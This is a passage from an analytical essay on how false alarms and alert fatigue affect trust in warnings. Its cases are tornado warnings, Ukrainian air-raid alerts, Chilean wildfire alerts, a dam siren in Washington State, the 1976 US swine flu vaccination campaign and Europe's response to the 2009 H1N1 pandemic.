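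It's less clear that the false alarms caused the harm. The false alarm ratio rose by only four percentage points, from 64% to 68%, but the program recommended salt on 56 nights out of 60. Advice that hardly ever changes gives people almost no information, and they might have ignored it even if it had been right more often. False alarms and the number of warnings rose together, so the experiment can't separate a cry-wolf effect from alert fatigue.

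The upper thresholds tested Roulston and Smith's proposal that forecasters should warn less often to win more compliance, and the results gave it little support. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no clear difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. At 40%, students said they trusted the forecasts about as much as before but stopped following the advice, perhaps because it had failed to warn them of 11 of the 18 freezes.

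Stating the probability of freezing worked better. At the 20% threshold, students who saw the probability alongside the advice had a compliance score of 1.20, compared with 1.11 for those who saw only the advice. Their average trust was also higher, at 2.83 compared with 2.42, though the difference could be chance. The expected cost of their decisions was $991 a night, compared with about $1,050 for advice alone and $920 for perfect use of the advice. Stating the odds also worked better in Bolton and Katok's game, which used a different task and different students.

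Unlikely dangers are an exception. In LeClerc's earlier experiments with the same task, salting was worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was above about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a predicted temperature, apparently because a figure like 20% sounded too low to bother with. LeClerc suggests that for rare and severe events it might help to say how much higher the risk is than usual, as doctors do when they tell smokers that they are several times as likely as other people to get lung cancer. But he notes that such comparisons can make people too cautious.

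Trust was also slow to recover. In one of the earlier experiments, where students had a small cash prize at stake, some received 60 nights of inaccurate forecasts followed by 60 nights of better ones. The better forecasts didn't restore their trust, whereas the reasonable villager of the previous section would have regained confidence after a few good warnings.

### The price of fewer false alarms

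In May 2011 a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, even though the warnings had been timely and accurate. Later research found that residents, who were used to frequent false alarms, had been slow to respond, and official reviews called for fewer false alarms. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examined 31 years of records and found an abrupt change in 2012, when false alarms fell and so did the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about.

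The share of tornadoes with a warning in force at touchdown rose from 26% in 1986 to about two thirds in the decade up to 2011, then fell to an average of about 51% from 2013 to 2016. Among tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance, the average notice fell from 18.8 minutes to 15.6. The United States records about 1,400 tornadoes in a typical year, so the lower share implies that over 200 more a year touched down without a warning in force.

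Brooks and Correia explain the change in tornado warnings after 2012 with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how much evidence they demand before acting. Storms that will produce a tornado tend to look more threatening on radar than storms that won't, but the two groups overlap, so a forecaster who demands stronger evidence will issue fewer false alarms and miss more tornadoes. The records after 2012 are consistent with forecasters demanding stronger evidence while remaining just as able to tell the storms apart.

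Their model shows how steep the trade is. Imagine 1,000 suspicious storms, of which 100 will produce a tornado, the proportion that Brooks and Correia assume. With a level of skill inside the range they give for 2008 to 2011, the results at two thresholds would be roughly these:

| | Tornadoes warned of | Tornadoes missed | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower threshold** | 67 | 33 | 201 | 75% |
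| **Higher threshold** | 51 | 49 | 108 | 68% |

The higher threshold cuts false alarms almost in half, but the false alarm ratio falls by only seven points because correct warnings also decrease. Detection drops by 16 points, about twice as much, which matches what Brooks and Correia found in the real records. The higher threshold prevents about six false alarms for each additional tornado it misses. If people's responses to warnings stayed the same, the change would be worthwhile only if missing a tornado were less than about six times as bad as a false alarm.

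Most of the newly missed tornadoes were weak, which makes the tradeoff look better. Fewer false alarms might also have improved the response to the remaining warnings, as reviewers hoped after Joplin. But even Simmons and Sutter, whose results best support that hope, calculated that false alarms and lead times had about equal effects on casualties. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by trading one kind of error for the other.

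When the National Weather Service missed its false alarm target in 2005, it explained that detecting more tornadoes meant more false alarms, and that emergency managers and journalists found this "tolerable" if warnings came earlier and caught more tornadoes. Bewley and colleagues found that since 2011 the agency has usually met its false alarm goal but consistently missed its goals of a 72% detection rate and 13 minutes of lead time. They also found that its parent agency does not assess how well tornado warnings communicate the risk, and recommended that it study how the warnings affect what people do.

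## Air-raid alerts in Ukraine and other repeated sirens

Most of the tornado studies relied on what people remembered doing or said they would do. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) had better data for *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, because they could track people's phones before and after thousands of air-raid alerts. They could also examine false alarms and time spent under alarm separately to try to distinguish a cry-wolf effect from alert fatigue, which LeClerc and Joslyn could not do in their icy-road study.

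### Following the phones

After Russia invaded in February 2022, the Ukrainian government worked with two companies on a phone app that sounds an alarm when an air attack may be coming. Sirens and the messaging service Telegram carried the same alerts. Van Dijcke and colleagues studied 3,256 alerts from mid-March through September 2022. They bought location data on about 17 million phones, roughly 60% of those in the country, from a company that collects it through other apps.

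For each alert, the researchers calculated how far phones in the area moved each minute, from ten minutes before the alert to thirty minutes after. People weren't already hurrying for some other reason in the ten minutes before. Movement rose sharply once the alert sounded, as it would if people were running for shelter.

The response was strongest in March–April and May–June, and much weaker in July–September. It declined less steeply in the countryside than in cities.

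### Why the response faded

People might have found shelter that required less travel, such as a nearby basement. Phones also record altitude, which would show people going down to one. In the first months, phones moved downwards after an alert, but by the last months this had almost stopped.

Many Ukrainians also follow the "rule of two walls", which means sheltering in a room with at least two walls between them and the street. To check whether the response to alerts fell because more people were doing this at home, Van Dijcke and colleagues looked only at phones that stayed at least 100 metres from home throughout the alert, and then only at phones that were moving. The response fell almost as much in these groups as in the whole sample. The test isn't conclusive, since offices have inner walls too, but the government had been publicising the rule since mid-March, so people probably didn't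 first learn of it in the summer.

The other possibility was a cry-wolf effect. If people had stopped responding because so many alerts were false, the response should have faded less in places where attacks had more often followed alerts. The study measured the share of false alarms in each area over the previous 14 days and split the sample at the median. The response faded about equally in both halves, and windows of seven and three days gave the same result.

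The researchers split the sample in half again, this time by how long each area had been under alert in the previous 21 days. The two halves responded alike in March and April, but later the response fell further in the areas that had spent longer under alert. The researchers conclude that alert fatigue was the main cause of the decline.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The paper's closing discussion describes the extra decline among people with long exposure as marginal, so most of the fall must have happened in the less exposed half as well. The test for a cry-wolf effect is also limited, because an alert could cover a whole province and an attack an hour's drive away would count as a true alarm. Over several months, a resident could learn that the attacks were real but seldom came near, and a comparison of false alarms over a fortnight would probably miss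 this.

Ignoring some alerts may also have been reasonable. About half of them lasted an hour or more, and sheltering every time means losing sleep and working time. Under the cost-loss rule, a person whose own chance of being hit is small enough should sometimes not take shelter.

Still, this is good evidence that people can respond less to warnings even when the danger is real and nobody has been discredited. Russia kept bombing, and the response fell even where the alerts had been more accurate. When people start paying less attention to warnings, past mistakes may not be the reason, and greater accuracy may not bring their attention back.

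### Casualties avoided and avoidable

Van Dijcke and colleagues also estimated how many casualties the alerts had prevented. They found that in the early months, casualties during an alert were lower when people had moved more after it began. They used that relationship to estimate that there would have been 1,617 more civilian casualties if nobody had moved, equal to 45% of the number recorded. The estimate falls to 1,269, or 35%, if people would have sheltered without an alert as much as they did after alerts in the final period.

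Both percentages compare the avoided casualties with the ones that occurred. The avoided casualties come to about 31% and 26% of the casualties there would have been without the response. The paper blurs this distinction in places by describing 35% to 45% of *potential* casualties as avoided.

They estimate that a further 8% to 15% of civilian casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding to alerts as they did at first.

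All these figures assume that people were safer because they moved. But when missiles arrive within a minute or two of the alert, people have little time to move and are also more likely to be hurt, which would make movement look more protective than it is. The estimates also assume that the early relationship still held in the summer, although they are adjusted for changes in how deadly the attacks were. They compare the alerts with no warning at all, so they measure the value of the whole system, including sirens, rather than the app alone.

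### What strengthened the response

On some days the government added a nationwide warning to the usual local alerts, because it had credible intelligence of Russian plans around an important date such as Victory Day or Independence Day. People responded about 50% more strongly to alerts on those days than to similar alerts in the same period, even though responses were generally weakening over time. Some of the difference may come from the dates themselves, since people spend public holidays differently from working days. But the result suggests that people who are tired of alerts will still react to a warning that stands out from routine ones.

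People near the front also responded more. Within the same alert region, being 275 kilometres further away roughly halved the response. The paper attributes this gap to how vividly people felt the danger, on the grounds that the chance of a strike shouldn't vary much within a region. That is debatable, because shorter-range weapons can reach only the places near the front. People near the front also became fatigued. In the last period their response declined too, and the gap narrowed.

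Van Dijcke and colleagues suggest that governments could revive the response to alerts with messages that make the risk more vivid. In July 2022, researchers tested different messages about evacuation, a much bigger step than going to the basement, on 2,006 Ukrainians from regions affected by the war. FREE Policy Briefs' *Saving Lives During War* (2025) concludes from the results that authorities should focus on evacuation logistics rather than on perfecting the message.

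### Wildfire alerts in Chile

In February 2024, wildfires around the Chilean city of Valparaíso killed 137 people. *Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) used records of about 580,000 phones from one carrier to count the phones connected to each mobile tower every 15 minutes, and compared the counts with the previous week's. Connections fell by more than 80% in some areas within an hour and a half of the first evacuation message, which was sent on the afternoon of 2 February. The first message of the next morning had no visible effect on the overall count, and in their statistical model the drop in warned areas was about a tenth of the first day's. Elejalde and colleagues suggest that alert fatigue explains the weaker response.

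People are unlikely to tire of alerts in a single night, and other details in the study also fit poorly with fatigue. Communities that received their first message on the second day also reacted weakly. On the first day, areas that had received no message emptied too, so many people probably left because of the fire itself or because they saw their neighbours leaving.

A better measure of the messages' effect is how much more the warned areas emptied than the unwarned ones. In high-income areas, this gap was about two thirds as large on the second day as on the first, a decline that could be due to chance. In middle-income areas, it shrank to about a fifth of its first-day size, and in low-income areas it disappeared. Fatigue may have contributed to these larger declines, but so may a change in the fire. The method also assumes that a phone that stops connecting to a tower has moved away,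 but a power cut would look the same in the data.

### The dam siren in Carnation

Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, lies 16 miles downstream of a Seattle-owned dam. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could flood the town, and people would have at most an hour to get out. In July 2020 the siren sounded and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. Residents jammed the roads trying to leave. A crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident. According to the science magazine Nautilus, there had been seven more false alarms by March 2024.

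One resident said that by then she would wait to find out whether an alarm was real before leaving, because "I just don't trust it anymore". The mayor said he had driven up to the evacuation site when the siren sounded and found that nobody else was coming.

This looks like a cry-wolf effect with little fatigue. People knew the siren was tested every Wednesday at noon, and after decades of those tests they still fled at once in 2020. Eight unexplained soundings in four years are too few to cause much fatigue, but they changed what people can infer from a siren outside the Wednesday test. If the dam has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given year, then with about two false alarms a year, a resident who hears the siren on a Tuesday faces roughly a 1-in-20,000 chance that the dam is failing. Waiting for confirmation is understandable at those odds, though it could be fatal if the roads jam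 again.

The evidence comes from only a few interviews, which don't all agree. The director of the town's senior centre said the alarms had left the centre better prepared to evacuate. People in Hawaii were similarly divided after officials mistakenly sent phones a warning of an incoming ballistic missile in January 2018 and took 38 minutes to correct it. In a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time.

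Nautilus also describes an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues that better isolates the effect of forecast errors. Over ten simulated seasons, participants spent less on protection when forecasts were prone to false alarms than when forecasts were more accurate. Participants spent more when forecasts tended to miss extreme seasons, apparently because they no longer trusted an all-clear.

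### Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

Evidence on Ukrainians' more recent responses to alerts comes mostly from interviews and official decisions, not measurements of people's movements. Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) describes some people rushing to shelters and others ignoring the sirens after more than four years of war. The six-year-old in the title began to panic at alerts only after a blast hit her family's apartment.

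Few people in Kharkiv, close to the Russian border, react to the sirens, according to *In Ukraine, mobile alerts are rarely used*, a Latvian report from bb.lv. One volunteer there said she used to go to the shelter but now sometimes just draws the curtains. So many people switched off the loud emergency broadcasts on their phones that the authorities largely stopped sending them. This fatigue is hard to reverse, because people who have silenced the alerts will not hear even the most important one.

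But some of these people are choosing which alerts to act on. Some regions have ten or more alerts a day, many of them for drones heading elsewhere. A journalist in Kyiv told bb.lv that he had turned off his app's notifications and read the details on Telegram instead, because an alert about a few drones 100 kilometres away was no use to him. Van Dijcke and colleagues found little sign of people doing this in 2022.

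People who ignore a siren may not feel safe. Shendetska's *Only 43% of people are ready to evacuate* reports on interviews with more than 13,000 displaced and other war-affected people. Over the year to April 2026, the share who did not feel safe rose to 59%, while the share prepared to evacuate fell to 43%. Ukraine's human rights commissioner blamed the reluctance to evacuate on the months that evacuees spend proving their right to assistance. Poor shelters may also discourage people from taking cover. The Ombudsman of Ukraine's *Укриття мають рятувати, а не створювати ілюзію безпеки* (2025) lists 37 cases, found in 510 inspections that year, in which a shelter on the official map did not exist or did not work.

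The government has tried to shorten the alerts and to make the serious ones stand out. In December 2025 it began issuing alerts district by district in most of the country, which spares communities that face no threat at that moment, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine introduces a new approach to announcing air raid alerts* (2025). On 20 June 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky asked people to take the coming alerts "especially seriously" because Russia had prepared a massive strike. His request was much like the special warnings of 2022.

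Until September 2026, people in a given region heard the same alert for a single drone as for a salvo of ballistic missiles. After seven days of continuous attacks on Kyiv, Zelensky announced two alert levels with different siren sounds (Heins, 2026, *Zelensky announces new air alert system*). Yellow means drones, and red means missiles or a massive combined attack. Businesses may stay open during a yellow alert if people can reach a shelter, but during a red alert work must stop and everyone must take cover (hromadske, *Ukraine introduces yellow and red air raid alerts*).

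Unlike the villagers in Roulston and Smith's model, Ukrainians can now tell a strong warning from a weak one. At 2:42 a.m. on 17 November 2026, alerts.in.ua's *SITREP — Ukraine Air Raid Warning Status* (2026) listed 37 areas under red alert and 46 under yellow. Three months earlier, all 83 would have had the same alarm. But the change carries a risk, since drones kill people too and some people will take a yellow alert as permission to do nothing.

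## The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign

In 1976 the United States government asked its whole population to be vaccinated against a strain of influenza that then failed to spread. The vaccine appears to have given several hundred people a paralysing illness, whereas sheltering from an air raid deprives people of time and sleep but rarely hurts them. The fullest account is *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study requested by Joseph Califano, who inherited the campaign when he became health secretary in 1977.

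### From one army base to the whole country

In January 1976, respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, a crowded army training base in New Jersey. Most of the influenza was A/Victoria, the strain then circulating widely. But laboratories also found a type of influenza virus that normally infects pigs in samples from five soldiers, one of whom had died on 4 February. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, count 13 cases, including the death, and estimate from blood tests that about 230 recruits caught the virus. It seems to have disappeared from the base before the end of February, and nobody ever isolated it elsewhere.

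The virus alarmed specialists because it resembled the one they blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to it. Leading experts also believed that a pandemic followed whenever influenza's surface proteins changed this much, as in 1957 and 1968. That same week Edwin Kilbourne, a prominent influenza researcher, argued in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years and that the next one was close.

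On 10 March David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), met his advisory committee on immunisation. Manufacturers had just finished making the next winter's vaccine and would soon slaughter the roosters needed to produce more fertilised eggs. Most committee members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't tell each other these figures. One member, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. According to a reporter who was present, he got no answer. The committee agreed that companies should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it, but didn't settle what evidence would justify giving it.

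Over the next two weeks the uncertainty largely dropped out as the warning passed from scientists to politicians:

| Date | Source | Chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| **10 March** | Most committee members, privately | 2% to 20% |
| **13 March** | Sencer's memo to his superiors | "strong possibility" |
| **15 March** | Health secretary David Mathews, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
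| **24 March** | President Gerald Ford, in public | "very real possibility" of an epidemic |

Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the campaign for him, later wrote that CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that someone on Mathews's staff had brought it up. That account is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memo, which listed as its second fact that a related virus had killed more than 400 of every 100,000 Americans in 1918 and 1919.

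Ford's advisers told him he could not win politically, whether or not a pandemic came. One of them thought the memo would leak if Ford refused, and called it "a gun to our head". On 24 March Ford asked a room of scientists to vote by show of hands, and the vote was unanimous. One of the scientists later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real. Ford then appeared before the press with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the two polio vaccines, and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

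### Insurers, coincidences and a real side effect

The manufacturers' insurers refused to cover the vaccine. They worried less about large awards than about the cost of defending an unknown number of lawsuits, many of them baseless, after some 200 million injections. The manufacturers would not release the vaccine without protection, and Congress was slow to provide it. At the start of August, the press began reporting that people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia were dying of a respiratory illness, now known as Legionnaires' disease. Swine flu seemed a possible cause for a few days, until laboratory tests ruled it out. By then, a bill to protect the manufacturers was advancing in Congress. Ford signed it on 12 August, so that people who believed the vaccine had harmed them would claim against the government instead of the manufacturers.

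*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) argues that the vaccine manufacturers' demand for protection from liability gave people the impression that something was wrong with the vaccine. A Gallup poll published at the end of August found that 93% of Americans had heard of the campaign but only 53% intended to take part.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic. The county suspended its programme, nine states followed, and news agencies started a national count of deaths. Millar pointed out that ten to twelve of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so some were bound to die just after an injection. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg consider the episode predictable and think officials should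 have published such figures in advance.

The Pittsburgh scare did less damage to the campaign than one might expect. Polls showed that fewer people planned to be vaccinated, but the number vaccinated each week rose from 2.4 million during the scare to 6.4 million in mid-November, as more states got their programs under way. Pittsburgh vaccinated nearly 43% of its adults, compared with 23% in Philadelphia.

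In the third week of November, a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis caused by nerve damage. When a state official phoned the CDC, the doctor he spoke to showed no interest in a single case. Within a week the official had heard of three more, one of them fatal, and reports were arriving from Alabama and New Jersey. Americans already suffered about 5,000 cases a year from other causes, so CDC staff had to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people. They put the risk of developing the syndrome from the vaccine at about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it at about 1 in 2 million.

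Officials halted the campaign on 16 December because they couldn't ask people to consent to a risk they had not yet measured. Neustadt and Fineberg say more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, while Sencer and Millar say 45 million. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a 2022 review, gives the excess risk as one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. OTA's *Cost Effectiveness of Influenza Vaccination* (1981), a report by the research office of the US Congress, links about 500 cases to the campaign.

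### One decision where there should have been two

Some journalists suspected an election-year stunt, but Neustadt and Fineberg are convinced that Ford simply wanted to protect public health. They put more of the blame on specialists who were overconfident in theories based on very little evidence. Scientists had good observations of only three pandemics, and nobody knew why the one in 1918 had been so deadly. Several people involved also had their own reasons to like the plan, including wanting to show what preventive medicine could achieve.

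Neustadt and Fineberg's most useful criticism is that Sencer presented making the vaccine and giving it as a single choice, "go or no go", to be made within two weeks. The egg supply forced a quick decision about manufacture, but the decision to vaccinate could have waited for more evidence. His staff had considered stockpiling the vaccine but rejected the idea, because a vaccine takes about two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that he could have named a trigger for starting vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Leading sceptics told them that their own states could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months of the virus reappearing, though that might have been too slow in a fast-moving pandemic.

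Officials had not agreed on what would make them reconsider the plan. In July, after five months without a new outbreak, Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists felt that the odds were falling every week, but Cooper had given no estimate that he could lower. If he had told Ford 10% in March, he would have had to give a lower figure in July, and Ford might have asked whether the plan still made sense.

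Neustadt and Fineberg's last criticism is that officials neglected their own credibility. Nearly everyone Sencer consulted thought a pandemic probably would not come, yet he planned mainly for the worst case. CDC staff foresaw in March that people would accuse them of crying wolf if nothing happened. Neustadt and Fineberg found no sign that Sencer or his superiors had considered this risk. A television science reporter told them that CDC had "lost its innocence" after being almost the last federal agency that journalists regarded as above suspicion.

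### The case for overreacting

Sencer and Millar defended the campaign thirty years later. They argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little, and that health officials must be willing to take risks on the public's behalf. The programme cost $137 million, which they consider trivial beside the cost of a pandemic. They also point out that after an early outbreak at an army base in the spring of 1918, widespread outbreaks did not follow until late summer, so a quiet spring in 1976 did not prove that the danger had passed.

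A rough calculation with the cost-loss rule supports them more than the campaign's reputation suggests. According to OTA, the 1957 pandemic contributed to about 70,000 American deaths, and flu vaccines in the 1970s were about 60% effective. If an equally deadly pandemic had struck the 213 million Americans of 1976, vaccination would have reduced the average person's risk of dying by about 1 in 5,000. The vaccine's own risk of death was about 1 in 2 million. Counting only deaths, vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of such a pandemic was above about 1 in 400, far below the committee's private estimates. If a case of Guillain-Barré counts as heavily as a death, the threshold rises to about 5%, which is within the committee's range.

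The calculation ignores money, overstates the benefit to healthy young adults, who seldom die of ordinary influenza, and uses a side effect that nobody had measured in March. Still, it suggests that the experts' warning about an unlikely event could have been sound, even though Mathews turned it into a false prediction. The campaign can't be credited with preventing a pandemic, because the virus had disappeared from Fort Dix months before anyone outside the trials was vaccinated.

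But the same arithmetic supports Neustadt and Fineberg on timing. A 10% chance in March may well have fallen below 5% by October, when the injections began. Sencer and Millar's argument is a good reason to make the vaccine early, but a weaker reason to give it to healthy people before the virus reappears. They concede that the decision to start vaccinating on the basis of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves "serious question and debate", and that Ford's personal involvement made the programme harder to change or stop.

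Fineberg has some sympathy with the officials. In *Swine flu of 1976*, published in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization in 2009, he said that anyone who calls the response to an unlikely catastrophe an overreaction will probably turn out to be right. Like Mackie, he compared the precaution to insuring a house. But Fineberg, who later led a review of the World Health Organization's response to the 2009 pandemic, still thought the single decision in March had been the basic mistake.

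### The missing pandemic and the harmful vaccine

OTA attributes the campaign's bad press mainly to the epidemic that never came and the vaccine's link with Guillain-Barré syndrome. These problems damage trust in different ways.

A winter without a pandemic is weak evidence against someone who gave a 10% chance of one. It should lower an undecided listener's confidence in them only from 50% to about 47%. But Americans heard of a "very real possibility" rather than a 10% chance, and those who took that to mean a pandemic was likely had more reason to feel misled.

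People did not need such reasoning about odds to judge the side effect. Officials had presented the vaccine as safe, and some people who trusted them became paralysed. People who ignored the advice were better off. After a false tornado warning, residents mostly told Lim and colleagues that they felt relieved, but people hospitalised by a precaution have little reason to feel that way. A harmful remedy damages trust more directly than a threat that never materialises, because it shows that the advice itself could hurt people, whatever the original danger was.

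CDC could have been better prepared for the Guillain-Barré cases. Michael Hattwick, who ran its monitoring of the campaign, had expected some neurological complications and thought Guillain-Barré was one of the three most likely, although he did not know how common they would be. Nobody worked out beforehand what to tell the public if complications appeared. Hattwick's monitoring system, which Sencer and Millar call the programme's "Trojan horse", was also much better than any before it, so it picked up a risk that earlier campaigns might have missed.

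Weekly vaccination numbers offer some evidence about which problem mattered more. In mid-November, after nine months without an outbreak, 6.4 million people were still vaccinated in one week. But the weekly number fell to 2.3 million in the second week of December, before officials announced the halt. Neustadt and Fineberg attribute the decline to several causes, including a shortage of vaccine for children, unenthusiastic private doctors and the absence of swine flu.

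With no swine flu to prevent, even a very small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome was hard to justify. Fineberg said that the cases would not have been "a blip on the screen" in a real pandemic. Most later studies of seasonal flu vaccines have found no link with the syndrome, according to *Is an Increased Risk of Developing Guillain–Barré Syndrome Associated with Seasonal Influenza*, a 2020 meta-analysis.

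### What happened to flu vaccination afterwards

The common claim that the campaign did lasting damage to public trust in vaccines rests largely on commentary. The Bulletin of the World Health Organization, for example, reports that "public health credibility suffered" without giving any figures. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small and might even prove positive, since millions of people had heard of flu shots for the first time, but they admitted that "nobody has good information".

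Flu vaccination rates did not obviously collapse after the campaign. CDC's *Influenza and Pneumococcal Vaccination Coverage Levels* reports that between 22% and 30% of Americans aged 65 and over had a flu vaccine each year from 1973 to 1985, except during the 1976–77 campaign, when 38% did. Similarly, OTA's figures for the whole population show that about 10% of Americans were vaccinated in a normal year during the 1970s, and that the share doubled during the campaign and returned to about 10% in 1977–78. By 1993, coverage among people aged 65 and over had reached 52%, although the later figures come from a different survey.

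This makes a large and lasting refusal of flu vaccines unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Without the scandal, some of the millions who were vaccinated for the first time in 1976 might have kept getting flu vaccines. Coverage among older people was only 23% in 1985, near the bottom of its usual range, and manufacturers distributed more doses in 1987 than in any year since 1976, according to CDC. So it took more than a decade for growth in flu vaccination to become clear. Vaccination rates are also an imperfect measure of trust because they depend on price, supply and whether doctors recommend the vaccine.

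A smaller federal programme in the winter of 1978–79 gives another hint about whether the 1976 campaign left lasting distrust. The government had originally hoped to provide eight or nine million doses to people at high risk, but *Influenza Immunization Program* (Hinman, 1979) reports that local projects gave fewer than one million by the end of January. Of the 48 projects, 43 said that late funding was an important reason, and many also mentioned poor public information and competition from a childhood vaccination drive. Hinman does not list distrust left over from 1976 among the reasons, though he reports the views of the people running the projects, not of those who stayed away.

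The evidence of damage in government is better. When Califano asked for money for a regular flu programme in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". Congress paid for part of the first year's programme but would not finance a continuing one. Califano had already removed Sencer as head of the CDC in early 1977. Many public health professionals took this as punishment for acting on a warning, and one leading epidemiologist told Neustadt and Fineberg that Sencer "was canned for doing his job".

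## The 2009 H1N1 pandemic and France's later lack of masks

Unlike the pandemic feared in 1976, the 2009 pandemic did happen, but it killed far fewer people than governments had prepared for. A new H1N1 influenza virus, soon known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico in April, and by 11 June laboratories had confirmed cases in 74 countries. That day the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic and raised its alert to phase 6, the highest level.

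Several European governments had signed "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers after an earlier bird flu scare, and these contracts took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses, enough to give most of the population the two doses manufacturers recommended. By March 2010, only 5.7 million French people had taken the vaccine. The government cancelled 50 million doses and resold others, but it still had 25 million that would expire by the end of the year. The vaccine bill came to €365 million.

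These figures come from *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report by the British politician Paul Flynn for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. France's low vaccination rate wasn't unusual in Europe. *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries* (Blank, Bonnelye et al., 2012) found that 12% of French adults and 11% of German adults had taken the pandemic vaccine by around the end of 2009, compared with 41% in the United States.

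### Flynn's charges and Fineberg's findings

The Council of Europe's inquiry began with a motion titled "Faked pandemics". Flynn accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason. He wrote that Britain's Department of Health at first announced that it expected about 65,000 deaths, but had recorded 360 by January 2010. He doesn't say how likely the department thought the higher figure was, so it is hard to judge whether the forecast was unreasonable.

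Flynn also suspected that drug companies had influenced WHO. The bank JP Morgan expected the vaccines to earn their makers $7 billion to $10 billion. WHO refused to name the members of the Emergency Committee that advised its director-general or to publish their financial interests, saying it was protecting the members from outside pressure.

His most damaging charge was that WHO had changed its definition of "pandemic". Until early May 2009, WHO's website described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". About five weeks before declaring the pandemic, WHO replaced this with a statement that pandemics could be mild or severe. WHO said it had never changed the basic definition, and a spokeswoman called the old text an error.

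WHO's pandemic phases measured how far the virus had spread, but many people thought they measured how dangerous it was. WHO says it consistently called the pandemic moderate, but the move to phase 6 activated national plans that governments had written for a severe one. Klaus Stöhr, who had run WHO's pandemic planning until 2007, said the move meant that governments should start their plans "whether they thought it was urgent or not". Ukraine's single air-raid alarm had a similar fault until September 2026.

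WHO's own review was less critical of the organisation. It was led by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the earlier study of the 1976 campaign. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control summarises the review in *WHO's Final Report on the functioning of the International Health Regulations*. Fineberg's committee found no evidence of wrongdoing under commercial pressure and concluded that WHO had not exaggerated the pandemic's severity. But it criticised WHO's communication and its secrecy about the Emergency Committee, and asked for a way to measure a pandemic's severity. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

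Flynn had complained in 2010 that some of Fineberg's reviewers also appeared to sit on the Emergency Committee whose work they were judging. This slightly weakens the review's conclusion clearing WHO. But Flynn offered grounds for suspicion, not proof, and WHO's secrecy had made the suspicion hard to dispel.

Flynn feared that the affair would destroy confidence in health advice before the next pandemic, which might be much worse. But he also wanted governments to be more critical of future pandemic warnings. These concerns are compatible if governments get better at telling strong warnings from weak ones, but a minister could easily take his advice as a reason to do less.

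### How many people died

Critics who called the response overblown based much of their case on the small death toll. By the end of August 2010, WHO had received reports of 18,449 deaths with a laboratory-confirmed infection. But doctors test only a minority of people who die of influenza, and many victims die of a later bacterial infection or of a chronic illness that the virus made worse.

In *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (2013), Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues looked instead for unusual rises in deaths from respiratory disease. They used records from countries with about 35% of the world's population and extrapolated to the rest. They estimated 123,000 to 203,000 deaths in the last nine months of 2009, roughly seven to eleven times the confirmed count, although that count covers a longer period.

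Estimated by the same method, an ordinary flu season causes 148,000 to 249,000 respiratory deaths, so the pandemic's total was not exceptional, but its victims were much younger. People under 65 accounted for 62% to 85% of deaths in the pandemic, compared with 19% in an ordinary season. On the study's central estimates, about 117,000 people under 65 died in the pandemic, compared with about 40,000 in an ordinary season.

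The 2009 H1N1 pandemic killed relatively few people in France. *Mortality Burden of the 2009 A/H1N1 Influenza Pandemic in France* (Lemaitre, Carrat and colleagues, 2012) estimated 613 extra respiratory deaths, with a plausible range of 125 to 1,188. The death rate was 2.8 times lower than in an average flu season, though it was 10.6 times higher than average among people aged 5 to 24. The last influenza pandemic to hit France hard, in the winter of 1969–70, had caused about 27,600 respiratory deaths.

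The later estimates show that swine flu killed many people. It is still fair to call the response overblown in much of Europe, where the toll was low and governments bought millions of vaccine doses that nobody used. The word is less fair to the original warning, because WHO was right that there was a pandemic. The alarm was false only for people who had understood it as a forecast of mass death.

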